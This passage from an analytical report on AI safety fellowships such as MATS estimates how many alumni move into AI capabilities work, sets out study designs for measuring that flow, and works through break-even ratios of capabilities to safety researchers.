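n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. For shares of 5 and 10 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

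| True shares in the two groups | People needed in each |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | About 140 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |
| 5% and 7.5% | About 1,470 |
| 60% and 80% | About 80 |

The last row could represent the shares in safety work. A single lottery with 100 fellows and 100 others could therefore detect a 20-percentage-point rise in safety work, but it would detect a difference between 5 and 10 per cent in capabilities work only about a quarter of the time.

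Kidd says MATS has supported 446 researchers in total, so even the largest fellowship has barely enough alumni for one group of 430. The admission-line comparison needs more fellows, because it can use only applicants near the line. If a quarter of those admitted were close enough, a study would need about 1,720 fellows, or 17 cohorts of 100, to obtain 430. A regression discontinuity analysis would need an even larger sample, because it has to estimate the slope on each side of the line as well as the jump.

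Thomas-Walters therefore recommended pooling data across programmes. She cited an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026. A quarter of them would be 500 to 625 people, which is enough for the simple comparison if nearly every programme takes part. However, pooling produces an average, which could obscure a fellowship that sends many people to the labs if several others send none.

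A null result from a small study can also mislead. Suppose a pooled study with 430 people in each group found 6 per cent of fellows and 5 per cent of near misses in capabilities work. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +4 percentage points. Reporting this as "no effect" would ignore the possibility that the fellowship had nearly doubled the share.

### Following whole cohorts

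The flow is easier to measure than its cause. A programme or an outside researcher could take a list of everyone who started each cohort, including dropouts, and look up their jobs one, three and five years later. The list has to date from the time of the programme, because an alumni page that organisers later edited may leave people out.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* shows why one early check isn't enough. Five months after the extension ended, a third of the fellows in the follow-up were doing independent research. They might later have joined a safety organisation, a lab's product team or neither, and it would take a later follow-up to find out.

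Dated job histories would also give a yearly rate of entry into capabilities work. If 400 alumni had finished an average of three years ago, they would have a total of 1,200 years of careers, and 24 moves would be a rate of 2 per cent a year. Researchers could then compare old and new programmes fairly, even though alumni of the old ones have had more time to move.

Some people will be impossible to find, and the report should show how much they could change the result. If researchers found 360 of the 400 alumni and 20 of those had capabilities jobs, the share among all 400 would be between 5 per cent, if none of the missing 40 had such jobs, and 15 per cent, if all of them did. Finding half of the missing people would narrow this range at least as much as any statistical adjustment. Christopher Clay's career histories for nine fellowships show that such a search is practical. To study cause,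 researchers would also need to trace a comparison group, such as applicants who were narrowly rejected or classmates.

### Starting from the labs

Tracing alumni forwards misses people who came from EA but never attended a programme, and their number is the biggest unknown in the estimate of 80 to 400 people at the three largest labs. To estimate it, researchers could ask a random sample of a lab's technical staff outside its safety teams about their backgrounds.

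Even a moderate sample would narrow the earlier range of 30 to 290 people for Anthropic. If 20 people in a random sample of 400 came from EA or a safety programme, the estimate would be 5 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, or roughly 90 to 220 people.

The lab itself is in the best position to measure the flow, because it has the staff list. Outsiders would have to sample public profiles, which can be badly incomplete or out of date. CVs also rarely mention a careers call or a student discussion group, so researchers would need to survey the people they sampled. The questions should cover specific events, such as attending an EA conference or taking the Giving What We Can pledge, since many people with such a history now avoid calling themselves effective altruists.

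A sample of lab staff can show what share of a lab's employees came from EA, but not what share of effective altruists joined a lab. A list of alumni has the opposite weakness. The staff sample also omits everyone who has left the lab. Repeating it each year would show how the share of current staff from EA changes.

### Estimating the people on no list

Researchers without a lab's cooperation could use a method that biologists developed for counting fish. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. To count people, researchers would replace the two catches with two overlapping lists.

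Suppose that 60 people in capabilities jobs at a lab appear on a list of pledge signatories, 50 appear on a list of conference attendees, and 15 are on both. The first list contains 15 of the 50 people on the second, or 30 per cent. If it also contains 30 per cent of everyone from EA in those jobs, the total is

N = (60 × 50) / 15 = 200

In this invented example, the two lists name 95 different people, so another 105 would be on neither, making a total of 200. Allowing for chance alone, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that total is about 130 to 260.

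The larger problem is the assumption that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. People who sign a pledge are surely more likely to attend a conference, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the true total is 300. A hundred are open about their ties, and each has a 50 per cent chance of being on the first list and a 40 per cent chance of being on the second. The other 200 are discreet, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being on each list. The lists would again hold about 60 and 50 people, but with about 20 in common, and the formula would give only about 150.

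Missed name matches would instead make the estimate too high. If five of the 15 people in common used a different name on each list, a researcher would find only ten matches and estimate 300. Both lists must also cover the same group on the same date. Researchers would first have to remove former employees and people in other kinds of work from the journalists' count of more than 60 pledge signatories at Anthropic. A third list, such as fellowship alumni, would let researchers check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than expected.

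### Fixing the rules before looking

A programme that holds its own data could analyse it privately and publish only flattering results. The participant who proposed the lottery made this complaint about retrospective studies in general. In reply, someone recommended posting the definitions and planned analysis publicly before anyone sees the data, and having people classify the jobs without knowing who had attended.

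In their plan for studying the pipeline, the researchers would have to state which definition of capabilities work is the main one, when they will check people's jobs, and how they will treat anyone they can't classify. They should also decide how to classify awkward cases, such as a start-up that sells both monitoring tools and training environments. Otherwise a critic and a defender could each choose the definition that suited them after seeing the numbers.

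Public profiles often list the fellowship, so to hide who attended, one person could prepare a file for each applicant with the employer, job title, team and recent publications, and remove any mention of the programme. Two others would then classify the job independently and settle their disagreements before learning which group the person belonged to. Hiding attendance matters most for vague titles such as "member of technical staff", because someone who knows that the applicant attended MATS may lean towards classifying the job as safety work.

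Misclassification also increases the sample a study needs. If coders wrongly put 5 per cent of the people who don't do capabilities work in the capabilities category, true shares of 5 and 10 per cent would appear as 9.75 and 14.5 per cent. The number of people needed in each group would rise from about 430 to about 740.

Rejected applicants gave a programme their details so that it could decide on their applications, and did not agree to have their careers tracked. Thomas-Walters said that programmes should either ask past applicants for consent or document why the research is a legitimate use of the data. In either case, researchers should work with coded identities and never report on individuals. Small groups need particular care, because a statement such as "One fellow from the 2023 cohort now works on pretraining at Anthropic" might identify a person without naming them.

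The direct costs could be small. One participant suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to complete a survey. At that rate, surveying 430 fellows and 430 narrowly rejected applicants would cost $43,000, less than 0.03 per cent of what Bergal's team gave away in 2025.

However, asking for consent can bias the result if people who do capabilities work are less likely to agree. Suppose that 10 per cent of past applicants do capabilities work, and that half of them agree to take part, compared with 80 per cent of everyone else. The study would find a share of only 6.5 per cent. Programmes could reduce this bias in future rounds by asking for permission on the application form, as Thomas-Walters suggested, before anyone knows what job they will end up in.

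## How many moves into capabilities work would cancel the gain to safety?

People who run safety programmes mostly accept that some of their alumni will go into capabilities work. They argue that the programmes still do good, because far more alumni go into safety and each of those helps more than a capabilities researcher harms. To put this exactly, let v be the value of one more safety researcher and h the harm done by one more capabilities researcher, measured in the same units. A programme that adds s people to safety and c people to capabilities has a net effect of

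v × s − h × c

and it breaks even when

c / s = v / h

If v is ten times h, a programme could send ten people into capabilities for each one it sent into safety before it did more harm than good. Someone who welcomes faster AI progress, as the founders of Mechanize do, would put h at zero or below, in which case no number of moves would cancel the gain.

### Why the usual answer is about ten

The case for a high v/h rests on neglectedness, the idea that an extra person matters more in a small field than in a large one. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and that each newcomer's effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the field. One more person then enlarges safety research by 0.1 per cent and capabilities research by 0.01 per cent. In general,

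v / h = (a / b) × (C / S)

where S and C are the sizes of the safety and capabilities fields, a is the good done by a 1 per cent increase in safety research, and b is the harm done by a 1 per cent increase in capabilities research. If the two increases matter equally, a/b is 1 and v/h is 10.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* used the same round numbers. If MATS sent 500 people into each field, there would be 10,500 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers, and the ratio between them would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered this much better, and thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of all fellows would go into capabilities. But improving the ratio is an easy test to pass, because if 500 people went into safety, the programme could send almost 5,000 into capabilities and still improve it.

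The figure of 1,000 safety workers is realistic. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 in non-technical safety work. The figure of 10,000 capabilities researchers is harder to justify because it depends on who counts as one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have roughly 7,900 technical staff outside their safety teams, about 7 for each of those 1,100 safety workers, or 13 for each technical one. If the capabilities field included all 519,000 AI developers in the United States, there would be about 470 for each safety worker. But the average developer in that group does much less to advance frontier AI than the technical staff at those three companies, so that ratio can't be applied to someone who joins a pretraining team.

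### What people have proposed

According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. Other critics worried that movement-building programmes fed capabilities research. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, answered that one more median MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy problems left to solve.

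In March 2026 a commenter writing for MATS put the break-even point much higher, at about 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, but added that 10 "isn't crazy". The commenter gave no calculation, but growth may explain part of the change. The safety field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40 per cent a year, while frontier companies doubled or tripled in size each year. If the whole capabilities field had doubled every year, v/h would have risen about threefold over those three years. If the field had tripled every year, v/h would have risen about tenfold, enough to turn 10 into 100.

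| Source | Date | Break-even or acceptable number in capabilities for each person in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Ngo, as another forum user described his view | A few years ago | 5 |
| Kidd | May 2023 | 5 to 10 |
| A participant in a discussion of university safety groups | Probably 2023 | Perhaps more than 10 |
| Another participant in that discussion | Probably 2023 | About 20, to avoid worsening the existing ratio |
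| Someone writing for MATS | March 2026 | About 100, with 10 also plausible |

The figure for Ngo is second-hand. The forum user who complained about meeting so many capabilities researchers said Ngo thought that gaining one safety researcher was worth tolerating or enabling five capabilities researchers.

These figures are all thresholds, but people have also guessed at the ratio that programmes actually produce. In the discussion of university groups, one participant estimated that the groups added one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers, with a range from one in 10 to one in 50, reasoning that they seldom attract students who weren't already interested in AI. The participant did not trust these numbers, and another doubted that the share going into capabilities was as low as one in 20 or even one in 10. A third warned that people who start out keen on safety may not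 stay that way, which matters because most of a student group's effect comes several years later.

MATS's own figure of eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities gives c/s = 0.125, which is one-fortieth of the lowest threshold in the table. At that ratio, the programme would do net harm only if one capabilities researcher did more harm than eight safety researchers did good.

### Placements are not the same as additions

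The formula depends on how many people a programme adds to each field, but the 8-to-1 ratio counts where alumni ended up. Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows go into safety and 10 into capabilities. If 50 would have gone into safety and 25 into capabilities without the programme, it added 30 people to safety and kept 15 out of capabilities, which is a gain whatever v and h are. But if 75 would have gone into safety anyway and none into capabilities, the programme added five safety researchers and ten capabilities researchers. That is two capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, or 16 times the one-to-eight ratio among placements.

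In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd leaned towards the first possibility. He reported that the median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only 10 per cent were undergraduates. He concluded that most would have ended up working in AI anyway. That is plausible, but "working in AI" includes safety work, so his conclusion doesn't show how many scholars the programme diverted from capabilities. In reply to a reader, he acknowledged that the chance to work with mentors from the big labs could attract ambitious AI researchers who don't care much about the risk. MATS therefore kept selecting for motivation even when it began to advertise more widely.

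Even the second example stays below every threshold in the table. For the defence to fail, something must be wrong with v or h.

### Average researchers and exceptional ones

Kidd's estimate compares median researchers, but the people who leave safety programmes for capabilities work are probably not median. Those who join a frontier lab are unlikely to work on obscure image generators, so his first reason for a low h doesn't apply to them. In the same post he argued that the good done by the other scholars would far outweigh the harm done by even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort, which he thought very unlikely. In a cohort of 90, like summer 2024's, a share of 4 to 10 per cent is four to nine people, so the outcome he thought very unlikely has probably happened. Some of those people probably have an above-average effect.

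This alone doesn't overturn his argument. If v is ten times the harm done by an average capabilities researcher, eight safety researchers do as much good as 80 average capabilities researchers do harm. Even if the one alumnus who leaves for capabilities were ten times as productive as average, the good would still far outweigh the harm.

A founder could cancel far more safety work than an average capabilities researcher. If 80 per cent of MATS's 446 fellows work in safety, that is about 360 people, who would offset about 3,600 average capabilities researchers with v/h at 10. In the invented example, a dozen founders and research leaders who brought AI forward by a year had about the same effect as 2,000 engineers. One such group would cancel more than half of the good done by all the MATS alumni in safety. A fair calculation would also have to include exceptional people in safety, such as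 the MATS alumni who founded Apollo Research.

New recruits may also matter less as AI systems take over research. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind frontier systems in research ability. If so, v would fall by about half for research jobs. But the same systems would make many new capabilities researchers redundant, so h could fall by as much and leave the ratio unchanged. Another participant replied that little of a safety worker's impact comes from research, and most comes from helping people understand AI and what is at stake.

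### Does safety research add up?

The formula also assumes that twice as many people do twice as much good. Some safety researchers disagree. They observe that talented newcomers tend to start new lines of research, so four times as many researchers don't finish any one line in a quarter of the time.

In one model from EA's main forum, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 years of one person's work. Researchers can divide 900 of those years into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Researchers could therefore finish in time if AGI were 26 years away, but if capabilities work brought it forward to 24 years, no number of safety recruits would be enough. On this view, the break-even ratio of capabilities moves to safety moves is close to zero.

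The conclusion depends heavily on how far away AGI is. If it arrives within ten years, 25-year projects won't finish in time, with or without a few months' acceleration, and only work that people can divide among themselves is still worth recruiting for. Kidd suggested in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution that AI systems might do decades of alignment research in a short period. The long projects could then finish in time, but only if people could trust the systems that did the work.

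The labs face similar limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means to divide it up and combine the results. If a lab already has more engineers than it can coordinate, one more adds little to capabilities, so h is small. Likewise, a shortage of senior supervisors makes v small. Diminishing returns in safety therefore lower the break-even ratio only if they are steeper than those at the labs.

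### A better ratio and less time

The aim of improving the ratio comes from Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technological development. His definition, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Differential technological development*, includes both slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. A programme that adds people to both safety and capabilities work speeds up both fields.

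Whether that is acceptable depends on why one wants slower progress in the first place. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness...* separates several reasons. One is ordering, which means having certain safeguards ready before a dangerous technology arrives. Another is gradualness, which means avoiding sudden jumps. The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers mainly concerns ordering, as a simple model shows. If capabilities researchers have K years of one person's work left before they reach AGI, they will finish in K/C years, and by then safety researchers will have done

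S × K / C

years of work. Only the ratio S/C matters.

If AGI takes 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work (K), then 10,000 capabilities researchers reach it in 10 years, and 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 years of work before then. If MATS adds 500 people to each field, AGI arrives about six months sooner, but the safety researchers do about 14,300 years of work first. For someone who cares only about safety research, this is a large improvement.

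Governments and the public, though, need calendar time to prepare. If the programme had sent 5,000 people into capabilities, the supposed break-even point, safety researchers would still do 10,000 years of work before AGI, but it would arrive after 6 years and 8 months, leaving legislators a third less time. Anyone who thinks laws and treaties matter as much as research should set the threshold well below ten.

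Bergal puts less value on the extra time. She expects most field-building programmes to increase the number of people working on catastrophic risk far more than they speed up AI development, but she gives no figure for either effect.

### When safety work speeds up capabilities

So far v has measured only the good that safety researchers do. Some of their work also makes AI more powerful. If each safety researcher speeds up capabilities as much as k capabilities researchers do, the net value of one more is v − k × h, and the break-even point becomes

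c / s = v / h − k

If v/h is 10 and k is 1, a programme can send up to nine people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety without doing net harm. If k rises to 10, it can't send any, and if k is higher still, it does net harm even when every graduate goes into safety.

This premise largely determines the result for an ordinary fellowship. With eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, the result depends almost entirely on the value of the eight, and even large errors in counting the alumni who move to capabilities matter little. At v/h = 10, the programme breaks even when k is about 9.9. A critic who thinks a given percentage increase in capabilities research does ten times as much harm as the same increase in safety research does good would put v/h at 1. The programme would then break even when k was only about 0.9, so it would do net harm if its safety researchers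 sped up capabilities as much as ordinary capabilities researchers do.

Nobody has measured k, and its average could depend mostly on a few projects. If one safety researcher in 1,000 made a discovery that helped capabilities as much as 10,000 ordinary researchers, the average would rise by 10. If v/h is 10, that would cancel the benefit of the whole field. RLHF is the obvious candidate, and people disagree enormously about its effect. For interpretability research on older models, k is probably far lower.

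Kidd doubts that anyone can keep k at zero. He said on the podcast that people would need enormous resources, a completely loyal team and strict secrecy until they deployed their system. He also said that progress in capabilities can help safety research. For example, researchers could not run interesting experiments on AI debate, in which models argue with each other to help a human judge, until models were good enough at it. He also thinks that the safety field grew because ChatGPT drew attention to AI, and that before then the field was too small for a year or two of delay to have produced much extra research. If he is right, h is smaller than it looks, though the argument about delay is weaker now that the field is much larger.

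One commenter on Bergal's post would count many safety researchers on the capabilities side. The commenter worried about work that makes current models behave well but won't extend to much more intelligent ones, because it may help companies deploy AI without solving the harder problem. If half of 80 safety placements did such work, 40 people would remain in safety and 50 would be in capabilities, including the original ten. That gives c/s = 1.25, ten times the published ratio. This is still well below 10, but a critic who puts v/h at 1 would call the programme harmful.

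### Habryka's test

Oliver Habryka judges programmes by where they put people, not by a ratio. In the same discussion, he asked whether a programme mostly sends people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, rather than into jobs where the main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, with some pressure to be accurate. He called this his best short test, though an incomplete one, and said he was willing to predict which kinds of programme would do good or harm.

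Habryka's test and the break-even formula can give different results for the same person. A fellow who joins a frontier lab's alignment team adds v to the formula, but may count against the programme under Habryka's test because her employer profits from more capable models. A training programme for journalists would probably pass the test. A policy fellowship might not, even if none of its alumni joined a lab, because government careers can reward people for seeking power.

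The test is useful because incentives affect k. An alignment researcher whose managers reward product improvements is likely to choose projects that help capabilities more than the ones she would choose at an independent non-profit. A headcount would not capture this, or a gradual change in her beliefs. Transfers to capabilities teams matter less. If a programme started with 80 people in safety and 10 in capabilities, and 5 per cent of those still in safety moved across each year, after five years there would be about 62 in safety and 28 in capabilities, and c/s would have risen to only 0.45.

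Habryka's test can indicate the direction of a job's effect, but not its size. Many lab safety teams work under both kinds of incentive, and a researcher there may do enough good to outweigh her help to the company. To find out, an evaluator would have to look at what alumni in safety jobs produce and how much of it contributes to more capable models.
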